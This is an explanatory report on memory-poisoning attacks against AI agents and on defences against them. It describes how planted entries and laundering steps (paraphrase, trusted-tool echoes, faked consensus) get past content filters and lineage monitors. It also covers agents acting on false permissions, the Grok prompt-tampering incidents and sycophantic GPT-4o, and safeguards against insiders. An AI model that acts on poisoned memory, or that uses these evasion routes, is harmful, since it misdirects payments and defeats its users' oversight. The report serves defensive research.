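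Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* reports on 2,614 simulated attacks, each followed over many steps. Tests that examined one step at a time could miss two of the four attack types, slow drift and hidden triggers, until their effects appeared in later interactions. A developer who tests an agent only briefly could therefore approve one that is already compromised.

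### Attacks on a memory already in use

MINJA's rates are the most quoted in this field, usually as over 95 per cent for injection and about 70 per cent for attack success. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues tested whether these rates hold when the memory already contains legitimate records, in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026). They tried 50 versions of the false explanation on a health-record agent whose memory held six legitimate entries, two of them about the victim.

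| Memory before the attack | Attack queries | Entries retrieved | Success, GPT-4o-mini | Success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2 | 3 | 62% | 52.9% |
| Six honest entries | 2 | 3 | 6.7% | 0% |
| Six honest entries | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13.3% |
| Six honest entries | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27.3% |

When the agent retrieved three entries, using four attack queries instead of two made no real difference. Retrieving more entries helped the attacker, because lower-ranked poisoned entries then reached the model. But in the last row, the agent could retrieve its whole memory of six honest and four poisoned entries, and most attacks still failed. The honest entries apparently helped even when the model also received the poisoned ones. Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be very difficult in a hospital system with millions of records.

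They describe the original tests as idealised, with little in memory beforehand. This is only partly fair, since Dong and colleagues had mixed their attack queries with 30 to 50 ordinary ones, but none of those mentioned the victim, so they competed less directly for retrieval. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, attack success fell from 68.9 to 31.1 per cent on MIMIC-III, but only from 95.6 to 88.9 per cent on a second hospital database and from 98.9 to 97.8 per cent in the online shop. They suggest that MIMIC-III's questions are short and alike, which makes it harder for the agent to retrieve the poisoned records. The size of a memory may therefore protect it less than the number of honest entries that resemble the victim's question.

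The January study also covered only one victim, one target and one question, on two small models, and its setup made the attack harder. Its agent ranked memories by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one text into another. A question with 100 characters of false explanation added is 100 edits away from the original question, while an honest question about the same patient might be only 40 edits away, so it would rank higher. MINJA's shortening is meant to remove this handicap, but all the attack queries in the study kept some of the explanation. Neither team ran the complete attack against a memory with many honest records about the victim.

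In *MemoryDojo*, Yang and colleagues ran a broader test with a newer model (GPT-5.6 Luna) and five memory systems. They gave each agent a history of about 48 harmless conversations, inserted one poisoned tool result, and let it continue with tasks in several fields.

| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the poison | Later tasks affected | Runs with at least one affected task |
|---|---|---|---|
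| A-MEM | 38.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 5.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 19.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 44.2% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

These results give some support to both sides of the dispute. Individual tasks were rarely affected, as Sunil and colleagues would expect. But a run contained up to 60 tasks, and nearly half of the runs with Memora went wrong at least once. The last column matters more for an attacker who needs only one misdirected payment.

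The choice of memory system made a large difference, but the effect varied between tests. Letta was unaffected in this test but had been the most affected system when the agents started with empty memories and worked in one field. Under those conditions, an attacker who tuned the text to the memory system raised Letta's share of affected tasks from 15 to 46 per cent. Yang and colleagues also found that poisoned entries can multiply. When an agent obeys a planted instruction, it may save a record of having done so, and the next session then retrieves two consistent entries.

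### Use outside research

In November 2026, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, thought that attackers did not yet use memory poisoning widely and that most demonstrations came from researchers, as O'Flaherty reported in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026). Most of the known cases fit this view. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, demonstrations have succeeded against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Dash and colleagues list attacks on Gemini and Amazon's Bedrock among "real-world incidents", but in both cases the attackers were security researchers.

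Some companies have tried to market themselves by planting recommendations in the memory of AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Most of the prompts sat behind a button that offered to summarise a page. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Because the text arrives as the user's own message, labelling schemes mark it as trusted, as they do hostile text that a user pastes in.

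Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many changed an assistant's later advice. It also notes that several behaviours people had reported in its Copilot assistant no longer occur. The attempts show that people outside research already consider the technique worth trying, and free tools let any website owner add such a button. The finding does not contradict Kasabji's view of criminals, because all the companies were legitimate businesses.

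There is less evidence that criminals use these attacks. Yang and colleagues support their warning about persistent memory by citing a May 2026 report by the security firm Socket about TrapDoor, a campaign that spread cryptocurrency-stealing code through 34 software packages. They do not explain what the code did to any agent's memory, so the citation does not establish whether criminals have attacked agents this way.

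The small number of reported crimes is also weak evidence that few occur. Microsoft could find the marketing prompts because each link contained its instruction in readable form. But if an ordinary email planted a false address in an assistant's memory, and the assistant sent one message to that address two months later, the victim would have little reason to suspect the memory.

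## Controlling what agents may write to memory and act on

A defender can intervene when an agent saves a memory entry, retrieves it or acts on it, but needs some basis for deciding whether to trust it. Suppose an assistant's memory contains a note that the supplier Brann has a new bank account. The defender can judge the note by its content (which sounds plausible), by how the assistant derived it (by summarising an email) or by its origin (a sender outside the company). The attacker chose the wording and can often disrupt the record of how the note was derived. The origin is much harder to falsify, provided the system recorded it when the email arrived.

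### Filters that judge the text

Many defences screen each entry before the agent saves it. *MemForm* (2026) describes a version in which a language model receives up to four candidate entries and some context about the task. For each entry, the model returns a decision, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short reason. The memory keeps the entry only if the model admits it with a confidence of at least 0.5. Other filters compare the entry with what the memory already holds, or look for statistically unusual text. *MEMSAD* (2026), which looks for unusual text, adds about 2 milliseconds to each write. A-MemGuard instead compares retrieved entries with each other, so it adds work to every query.

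The benchmark *MemPoison*, which is unrelated to the attack of the same name, tests such filters on 1,227 cases at three levels:

- In a direct attack, one entry contains the whole falsehood, for example that a company's software service has moved to an address the attacker owns.
- In a composed attack, several entries are harmless individually. One mentions two environments for deploying software, another describes the new one as faster, and a third gives its address.
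- In a triggered attack, the entry takes effect only in a certain situation, for example by telling the agent to copy every end-of-month report to an outside address.

The table shows how often the agent gave the attacker's intended response, averaged over ten models.

| Defence | Direct | Composed | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
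| Language model as judge before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Retrieval weighted by source reliability | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Consistency check, unusual-entry filter and weighted retrieval together | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check removed 89 per cent of the direct attacks but only 56 per cent of the composed ones and 64 per cent of the triggered ones. A filter that examines one entry at a time is unlikely to catch three entries that are harmless individually but harmful together. The pattern is less clear for triggered attacks, because the language-model judge cut them by about three-quarters, the same as for direct attacks. An instruction to copy reports to a stranger looks suspicious no matter when it takes effect. None of the defences in the table lowered accuracy on clean tasks by more than a percentage point.

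Coordinated attacks may also leave traces in the log of memory writes. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) uses this log to check each batch of entries that the agent retrieves. Its filter first looks, without using a language model, for entries that share a writer, arrived in a burst or came from the same context. It flags batches with clear signs of coordination, lets clean ones through, and sends borderline ones to a language-model judge.

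The judge's threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for limiting false alarms. The developer runs the judge on *N* harmless batches and sets the threshold so that roughly a chosen share α of them would raise an alarm. If later harmless batches resemble these, the chance of a false alarm is at most

α + 1/(*N* + 1)

With α at 5 per cent and 99 harmless batches, the limit would be 6 per cent. In Deshmukh and Das's tests, the limit was about 8.2 per cent.

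The check of the log caught at least 93 per cent of attacks whether the judge of individual entries was Mistral 7B or Llama 3.1 70B. The judge itself caught none with Mistral and 31 per cent with Llama. The guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed attacks. An attacker who needs only one entry, such as the email about Brann's account, creates no burst in the log and no other malicious entries to match it with.

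### Falsehoods that look genuine

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tests a simple poisoning attack on Aegis, Karunanidhi's own open-source memory system. Aegis screens every entry before saving it, and in a separate test this screening caught 83 per cent of prompt injections. The attack used plain false statements in ordinary conversation, such as that a user with 20 Spotify playlists had 15. The screening rejected none of the 360 false entries. They made up 1.2 per cent of the memory, and accuracy on a standard set of questions fell from 85 to 30 per cent. To reject the playlist entry, a filter would need the correct number from another source, and an agent with such a source would have little need for the memory.

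Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, proved a limit of this kind. Let *p*_L be the probability that a system accepts a value from a legitimate record, and *p*_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's record. If the system has only the text to go on, then

*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A)

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between genuine and forged text, which is 0 if the two look identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is 0.1 and the company wants its assistant to accept 95 per cent of genuine notices about bank accounts, the assistant will also accept at least 85 per cent of forged ones. A better model may get closer to this limit but cannot pass it.

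The limit is much less restrictive for injected instructions. Genuine bank notices rarely tell an assistant to ignore its rules, so they are easy to distinguish from text that does. Text filters are useful against careless attackers and obvious commands, but a system cannot rely on them to prevent a payment to a forged account number.

### Derivation records and laundering

A derivation record links each entry to the material it came from. MemLineage, which Ciyan Ouyang and Rui Hou published in 2026, signs these records and checks them before sensitive actions. If the note about Brann's account links back to an outside email, the system can refuse a payment that relies on it. But the system has to estimate which sources influenced a note that a language model wrote. Lin, Hao and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) that MemLineage's guarantee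 requires the critical links to stay above an attribution threshold, so the protection fails if the email's estimated influence falls below it.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, a preprint from June, describes three ways in which an attacker can launder an entry:

1. **The agent's own summary.** The assistant rewrites the email as a note in its own words, and the link to the email disappears.
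2. **An echo by a trusted tool.** The assistant passes the account number to a trusted tool, such as an invoice formatter, which includes it in its output. The number now appears to come from the tool.
3. **Faked agreement.** The attacker sends several emails that give the same account number, and a system that counts sources treats them as a consensus.

Inspecting the note afterwards cannot undo the first kind of laundering. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) explains that the note can be the same whether or not the user authorised something. The system can distinguish the two cases only if it separately stores whether the user gave authorisation.

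An agent's memory can also come to hold false permissions when nobody is attacking. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, had seven language models maintain an agent's record of what it was allowed to do in purchasing, security and finance tasks. In the worst case, the record permitted 45.4 per cent of unauthorised requests. Once a false permission was in memory, agents acted on it in 99 per cent of trials. Safeguards on the memory reduced the problem but could also block legitimate actions.

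### Malleability and the three theorems

Louck ranks labels in the order untrusted, agent, trusted. Let *D*(*x*) be the label that a defence gives to item *x*, and let τ be any series of the three laundering steps. The defence is malleable if, for some *x* and τ,

*D*(τ(*x*)) > *D*(*x*)

and non-malleable if this never happens. A lineage system that trusts any note without a link to an outside source is malleable, because summarising Brann's email raises its label from untrusted to trusted.

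Louck's own design, TMA-NM, ties each item's authority to its origin. A monitor outside the model labels data when it arrives, based on the channel it came through and not its wording. Data from the user or a trusted tool may drive consequential actions such as payments. The agent's notes may inform its work but cannot justify such an action, and outside material has no authority. Anything derived from outside material keeps the outside label. A tool's output takes the least trusted label among the inputs the agent passed to it, so outside material gains no authority when a trusted tool repeats it.

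The security property to prove is that no item of untrusted origin causes a consequential action, unless at least two independent trusted parties confirm its value or the user freshly approves that exact action. Louck used a model checker, a program that explores every state a small abstract system can reach. The system had three memory slots and at most two sessions. It yielded three theorems:

- **Content and lineage are not enough.** If the decision depends on an item's text or on a derivation link that laundering can break, some sequence of steps violates the property. The checker found one: save an untrusted item, paraphrase it, act on it.
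- **The system needs origin binding at the time of writing.** With it switched off, the checker again found a violation.
- **Origin binding with independent confirmation is enough.** None of the 3,270 reachable states violates the property.

Real memories have far more than three slots, so Louck also had the checker start from every state that satisfies a slightly stronger condition, including unreachable states, and confirm that no single step breaks that condition. New items go only into empty slots. Paraphrasing changes only the text and the links, which the gate never reads. Raising an item's authority requires two confirmations, and acting requires passing the gate. None of these rules seems to depend on the number of slots or sessions, but that argument was made by hand, and there is not yet a full machine-checked proof covering every size.

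The theorems prove less than their names suggest. The third holds largely by construction, because the condition for acting is the security property itself. The check does confirm that no other sequence of steps in the model leads to an action. The second theorem shows that this model fails without origin binding, but it doesn't rule out other designs that work without it. All three theorems assume that the labels are correct.

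### The authorisation rule at work

Before a consequential action, TMA-NM's gate goes through these steps:

1. Take the value that matters for security, such as the payee's account.
2. Collect the untrusted items in the retrieved memory that push for this value. If there are none, allow the action.
3. Count the independent trusted parties that confirm the value. If there are at least two, raise the items' authority and allow the action.
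4. If the user has freshly approved this exact action, use up the approval and allow the action.
5. Otherwise, refuse.

Suppose the assistant's note lists Brann's new account as ending in 4471, and the user asks the assistant to pay Brann's latest invoice. The note came from an outside email, so the gate requires support for the new number.

| Support for the new account | Confirmations that count | Decision |
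|---|---|---|
| The email | 0 | Refuse unless the user approves |
| The email and four more like it | 0 | Refuse unless the user approves |
| The email and the company's supplier register | 1 | Refuse unless the user approves |
| The email, the register and a second service run by the register's vendor | 1 | Refuse unless the user approves |
| The email, the register and the bank's confirmation service | 2 | Pay |

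The payment needs two trusted confirmations to go through without the user's approval. With only one, it waits for that approval, even if Brann really has changed banks. The confirmations are a form of endorsement, and Louck traces the need for two parties to Clark and Wilson's separation of duty. The parties must have separate identities, belong to separate organisations or departments, and not draw on the same data. The user's approval covers one tool, one account and one amount, and can be used only once. It is void if the account number changes before payment.

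Under a literal reading of the rule, step 2 allows the payment based on the register alone if the assistant looks up the account there and no email mentions it, but the gate requires a second confirmation if an outside email gives the same correct number. An attacker could therefore make the assistant ask for approval constantly by sending emails full of correct account numbers.

### Test results

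Louck tested five rules on eight language models from six vendors, running the direct attack and each kind of laundering 24 times per model. All five rules allowed every legitimate action that had enough confirmation.

| Rule | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Unconfirmed outside values that the agent used without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% | 100% |
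| Score for suspicious content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Labels within a single session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Origin binding (TMA-NM) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Changing the content filter's threshold did not make it effective. In a separate test on three models, a language model scored each entry for malice. A threshold strict enough to stop every laundered attack also blocked every legitimate action, and one that allowed every legitimate action let 26 per cent of the attacks through.

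How well lineage works depends on whether the system allows or refuses an action when it cannot tell where an entry came from. When it allowed the action, attacks through summaries succeeded 78 per cent of the time and attacks through echoes 74 per cent. When it refused, attacks through summaries stopped working, but those through echoes still succeeded 74 per cent of the time, and the system blocked every legitimate action whose history was unclear. Attacks through faked agreement failed under both policies.

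Louck also removed parts of TMA-NM one at a time, using attacks with open, disguised and forged-confirmation wording. Without origin binding, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. When Louck removed the route for confirming outside values, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 77 per cent of tasks, down from 96, because it could no longer act on outside information that was true and well confirmed. Removing the tamper-evident log of decisions, which lets an auditor find mistakes later, changed neither the attack success rate nor the share of tasks completed.

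TMA-NM also worked with Mem0, a widely used memory framework that rewrites what it stores. The monitor keeps its labels in its own record, so Mem0's rewriting cannot change them. Attacks succeeded in 50 per cent of runs without TMA-NM and in none of 96 runs with it. Louck then recreated four published memory attacks, which succeeded in 38 per cent of runs against an undefended agent and in none of 1,152 runs against one using TMA-NM.

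### How far to trust the results

This is a single-author preprint, and Louck built simplified versions of the rival defences for the tests. The rule representing CaMeL and FIDES treats everything in long-term memory as clean, so it scores exactly the same as no defence in every column. That result is weak evidence about similar systems that do label memory, such as Girrens and Wang's SPA. The lineage rule is a fairer comparison, because Louck gave it perfect links wherever laundering had not broken them, but it is still a simplified version of MemLineage.

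The zeros for TMA-NM are also largely to be expected, because a fixed rule refuses every unconfirmed outside value and nearly all the attacks depend on such a value. The tests mainly confirm that the program applies the rule. The 100 per cent figure for legitimate actions counts only those with two confirmations available, and Louck leaves open how often real companies have two independent sources for a routine payment.

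The untrusted items in step 2 are also hard to find. The gate can read the account number from the tool call, but it must also trace the number to the memory entry it came from. Part of the study did this by matching text, and Louck concedes that an attacker could evade the match by disguising the value. An agent might also piece an account number together from several entries. If the gate misses the connection, step 2 allows the payment.

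Like CaMeL and FIDES, TMA-NM does not stop false text from misleading the user. A false entry can still make the assistant recommend one supplier over another.

A compromised trusted tool is the main remaining risk. In a test on three models, an attacker who controlled one trusted source never succeeded when the gate required confirmation from two. When the attacker controlled two independent sources, 67 per cent of attacks succeeded, and requiring three confirmations reduced this to zero. When the two sources belonged to the same organisation, a monitor that only counted sources also let 67 per cent of attacks through, while one that checked for shared ownership let none through. The check works only if the monitor has information about the connection, and two services with different owners may still buy their data from the same supplier.

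No independent replication appears to exist, but several papers have responded. Karunanidhi acknowledges that Aegis assumes attackers cannot raise the trust level of their own entries, and that Louck shows this is difficult to ensure. Lin and colleagues note in their survey that TMA-NM relies on each implementation to label and trace origins correctly.

### When a summary takes the user's place

Fei and colleagues show how easily real products can get the label wrong. Programming agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex compact long conversations by replacing earlier parts with a summary. In all 1,108 automatic compactions the researchers recorded, the product inserted the summary as a user message. A monitor that assigns labels by message role would label the whole summary as the user's words, including anything the model copied from a hostile page.

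They tested the effect on Progent, the policy engine, setting it to write a new policy for each request. The user had already named an account for the rent, and a planted notice gave a different one as plain data. When the user then asked the agent to pay, the policy based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91 per cent of cases with one policy-writing model and 59 per cent with another. The policy based on the user's own messages never allowed that payment.

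Their remedy gives the agent and the policy engine different inputs. The agent reads the summary as before, but the engine receives only what the user wrote, word for word. Three checks protect this text:

- A cryptographic tag on each user message, made when it arrives, stops an attacker from inventing one.
- A tag on the ordered list stops an attacker from repeating or rearranging old messages.
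- A count stops an attacker from leaving one out, such as a cancellation.

If any check fails, the engine permits no tool calls, so an attacker can block the agent's work but cannot influence the policy. In 40 attacked runs, no attacker action succeeded. The scheme does not help when the user relies on a document for the account number, as in "pay the attached invoice". In that case, the system must authenticate whoever supplied the document.

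### ClawMMU

*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, October 2026) proposes protecting an agent's memory much as a processor protects a program's. A processor's memory management unit checks permissions on every access, regardless of what the data means. ClawMMU labels each piece of memory with its owner, the tasks that may use it, its origins and its authority. A small monitor checks these labels when content enters the model's context, when the agent saves it, when it comes back from storage, and when it supplies a value for a tool call.

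A memory derived from several inputs takes the lowest authority among them, as in Biba's low-water-mark policy. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes much the same principle, that a summary may preserve information but must not have more authority than its source. Hu and colleagues also count the model as an input of the lowest authority, because injected text can steer what it writes. Everything the model saves, even a faithful summary of the owner's instructions, therefore stays at the lowest level until the owner approves it.

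Labels can also become outdated. Suppose the owner learns that Brann's email was forged and revokes it. The assistant may have already copied the account number into summaries, search indexes and backups that nobody can track down. ClawMMU gives every source a counter that starts at 0, and each derived entry records the counters of all its sources. Revoking the email raises its counter to 1. If the assistant later retrieves a summary derived from the email, the monitor no longer accepts the summary's label, because the summary recorded 0. The current counters are stored outside the agent's checkpoints (saved copies of its state), so restoring last week's checkpoint does not make the forged account valid again. According to Hu and colleagues' comparison, neither TMA-NM nor MemLineage revokes derived memory this way.

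ClawMMU also has a safer default for values of unknown source. A reviewer marks each tool argument as one the monitor must check or one that may come from anywhere, and the monitor blocks calls with unmarked arguments. If the monitor cannot trace a value it must check, it gives the value the lowest authority and prompts the owner. TMA-NM's step 2 would allow the same value because no untrusted item would appear to support it.

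The monitor controls the values in a call but not the model's decision to make it, so an injection could still lead the assistant to pay the wrong supplier if the owner has approved that supplier's account. Hu and colleagues have not yet built ClawMMU, so nobody knows how many attacks it would stop or how often it would interrupt the owner. It could interrupt often, because the model's own notes never have authority.

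### Requirements for a governed memory

A memory also has to support audits, keep users' data separate, and delete data on request. Lin and colleagues combine these needs in a framework they call verifiable memory governance, which sets five requirements.

| Requirement | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Write authorisation | Every entry has an authenticated source that was allowed to write it at the time |
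| Provenance visibility | An auditor can trace every entry, through all summaries and merges, to the original writes |
| Principal-scoped retrieval | A search returns only entries that the person or agent asking may use |
| Rollbackability | The owner can restore an earlier state of the memory, without bringing back anything deleted or revoked since |
| Verified forgetting | After a deletion, a stated set of probing questions exposes the content with at most a chosen probability |

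An empty memory would trivially meet several of these requirements. Lin and colleagues therefore also require the agent to reach a set score on tasks that need memory, and this score must be higher than the agent gets with its memory switched off. The tasks and the score must be fixed before the test so that a developer cannot choose them to suit the result.

The five requirements do not determine whether the agent may act on an entry. The forged email about Brann could meet all of them if the company's policy lets the assistant save outside mail. Lin and colleagues recognise this gap and cite TMA-NM's origin-bound authority as one way to fill it. TMA-NM, however, barely addresses who may read an entry or how to remove one.

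### The cost on harmless tasks

An agent handles far more ordinary requests than attacks, so even a small loss on ordinary work can outweigh the benefit of a defence. In *The Price of Safety*, a September study since revised, Bhowmik (2026) measured this loss for four simple defences. The agent read the first 150 turns of each of five long conversations that contained no attacks, then answered 255 questions about them. Bhowmik ran every configuration three times.

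| Defence | When it acts | Harmless items blocked | Change in accuracy (points) | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for known injection phrases | Before saving | 0% | +0.7 | 0% |
| Origin check | Before saving | 0% | +0.8 | 0% |
| Language model looking for anomalies | Before saving | 0.4% | +4.7 | 1.5% |
| Language model rating each retrieved entry | At retrieval | 2.2% | +0.6 | 3.0% |
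| All four | Both | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of retrieved entries | +4.7 | 4.5% |

None of the defences detectably reduced accuracy, although the study could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. Bhowmik does not count the gain of 4.7 points as a benefit. Blocking one turn changed the entries the agent extracted from later turns, and rebuilding the memory could shift accuracy for one conversation by up to 9 points even when a defence blocked nothing.

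Accuracy also understated the harm, because most of the entries that the retrieval filter withheld were not needed for the answer. The filter withheld at least one entry for 14.9 per cent of questions, and an audit of 50 withheld entries found good grounds for withholding only two. The filter rated each entry without the question or the conversation the entry came from, which probably made it withhold too many.

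An earlier version of the study reported that this filter lowered the score by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that the filtered agent had answered with a different language model from the unfiltered agent. The change of model accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points, and the remaining 1.5 could have been chance.

The study has little bearing on origin binding. Its conversations carried no origin labels, so the origin check treated every turn as the user's and could not block anything. Bhowmik also did not test any gate on actions.

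Karunanidhi's experiments suggest that an origin check strong enough to block false entries can also block correct ones. Aegis ranks entries by their similarity to the question plus a bonus for a trusted channel. With the original settings, the bonus had no measurable effect, because it could make up for a similarity gap of only 0.175, while false entries worded like the question had gained 0.32 in similarity. A larger bonus raised accuracy under attack from 32 to 70 per cent in a memory where most untrusted entries were harmless. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the ranking excluded them on all 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4 per cent. Karunanidhi proposes reserving a limited number of places for untrusted entries instead, but has not built this.

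TMA-NM avoids that loss by letting the agent read untrusted entries and restricting only what it does with them. Its gate takes about a millionth of a second and uses no extra tokens. But the user has to approve each action that lacks two confirmations, and nobody has measured how many approvals this requires in ordinary work.

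## Authorised changes to the core: approval, rollback and repair

A memory gate can refuse every change from outside, but the owner still sometimes has to change the core to correct a bad rule or replace flawed weights. Whoever controls how those changes are made controls the core. In 2025, changes to the instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok repeatedly reached the public without proper review.

### The edits to Grok's prompt

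In February 2025, users reading Grok's system prompt, which xAI had left open to them, found a line telling it to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025), and xAI reverted it.

On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone edited the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* notes that xAI did not name the person responsible.

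According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a 24-hour team to catch bad answers that automated systems missed.

The next failure came on 7 July, when an update to other code in the system brought back instructions that xAI had retired, and Grok posted antisemitic messages. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that a sentence xAI blamed for the posts appeared nowhere in the published history of its prompts. xAI updated that history by hand, and he recommended that it publish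 each new prompt automatically on deployment.

Users also objected that month to an instruction xAI had deliberately added, which told Grok to assume that some information from the media is biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). A review process might not have stopped this change, because the company wanted it.

### Approval by several people

The usual protection against a lone insider is approval by two people, a form of separation of duty. In the February and May cases, the live system accepted a prompt that had not gone through review. To make approval binding, the program that loads the prompt has to enforce it:

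1. One employee proposes a new text, and another reads it.
2. Both sign the text's digest, each with their own private key.
3. The loader checks the signatures against a list of approved keys and refuses the text unless two different people have signed it.
4. The loader records the text in a public log before using it.

If an employee edits the file directly, the loader then rejects the edited text. The loader has to check the complete prompt that reaches the model. If it checks only the main prompt file, other code can still add retired instructions, as happened in July. Anyone who can replace the loader or edit its list of keys remains part of the trusted base.

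If two people must both sign a change, the owner can no longer change the core once either of them loses their key. A threshold signature avoids this by accepting signatures from any *k* of *n* key holders. In the simplest version, the loader counts separate signatures. More elaborate schemes give each holder a share of one private key, and any *k* holders can produce a single signature without anyone holding the whole key.

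Suppose a thief takes the only copy of one key and another holder loses theirs. The thief has one key, and the owner has *n* − 2.

| Signatures required | Can the thief sign alone? | Can the owner still sign? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 of 2 | No | No |
| 2 of 3 | No | No, with one key left |
| 2 of 4 | No | Yes, with two left |
| 3 of 5 | No | Yes, with three left |

If the thief only copied the key, its holder can still use it, so 2 of 3 is enough. In general, to survive *s* stolen and *l* lost keys, the owner needs *k* > *s* and *n* ≥ *k* + *s* + *l*. The remaining holders should then sign a new list that drops the stolen and lost keys.

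If each of three keys had an independent 5 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least two would be about 0.7 per cent. Real thefts are rarely independent. One phishing campaign can catch two key holders who use the same login system, and one manager can pressure two subordinates. An approver who signs without reading also reduces two-person approval to one person's decision.

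### Public logs and version numbers

A public log lets outsiders check what the owner has approved. When xAI changed Grok 4's prompt later in July 2025 to fix some faults, Willison could link to the exact edit on GitHub. But a log maintained by hand can omit text that is in use, as the missing sentence in the antisemitism case shows. If the loader accepts only logged text, the company cannot run a prompt it forgot to log. Users still have to trust that the company runs this loader, unless hardware attestation confirms it.

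Signatures on old versions remain valid, so an attacker who cannot sign anything new can try to reinstall an earlier prompt or model with known flaws. The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for distributing software updates, guards against such rollback attacks. Each release carries a signed version number, and the client (the computer that installs the update) stores the highest number it has received and rejects anything lower.

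TUF divides the signing among several roles. Uptane, a version of the design for cars, describes four:

- The targets role signs the digest and size of each file.
- The snapshot role signs a list of the files that the owner released together, so an attacker cannot combine an old tokenizer with new weights.
- The timestamp role signs a statement of whether anything new exists.
- The root role signs the list of keys for all the roles, and can revoke them.

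The timestamp protects against a freeze attack, in which an attacker withholds updates. Its signature expires quickly, so a client that receives no fresh one can detect that something is wrong. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the timestamp by far the most controversial part of TUF, because it addresses a narrow threat. The owner of a rule file that changes twice a year would have to keep a signing service running all year to confirm that nothing has changed.

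The Update Framework also describes a fast-forward attack, in which someone with a stolen key publishes a release with a very high version number, so that clients reject every genuine update as too old. To recover, the root key holders replace the stolen key, and clients discard the version numbers signed with it.

Rollback protection also complicates legitimate repairs. Suppose version 41 of a model is sound and version 42 is poisoned. Clients will reject an attempt to restore version 41, so the owner must sign its weights again as version 43. The restoration is then an authorised decision with its own log entry. OpenAI made this kind of decision when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, though it controlled the servers and did not need users' computers to accept the older model.

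### What developers report

In May 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described the security measures it had adopted for its most capable model at the time. An employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Changes to the code repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure must be signed, and some need additional reviews.

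These controls differ in what the second person approves. Approval for access lets an employee work with the weights for a limited time but does not by itself cover what they do with them, whereas a code review covers one exact change. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time, but text hidden in a change could sway Claude's review.

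The security standard behind these measures mainly addressed theft. It excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights, even though they are the people best placed to tamper with a core. Anthropic later widened its aims. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2026 version of the company's safety policy requires protection against insiders and recommends that the industry extend this up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic's safety roadmap lists sabotage and manipulation of models alongside theft.

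Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether answers in live service come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which caught one rare and harmless integrity fault. A working version could help a company check that the weights it runs are the ones it approved.

xAI's framework of June 2026 lists system prompts among its safeguards, as high-priority instructions that enforce its basic refusal policy. For security, xAI (2026) cites encryption of the weights, access based on each employee's role, and real-time monitoring for unauthorised transfers. Its section on security does not mention a second approver for changes to either weights or prompts. xAI may have such a rule internally, given what it promised in May 2025.

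Few companies publish their system prompts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic and xAI did, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers did not. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its own website and apps, but they omit some tool descriptions.

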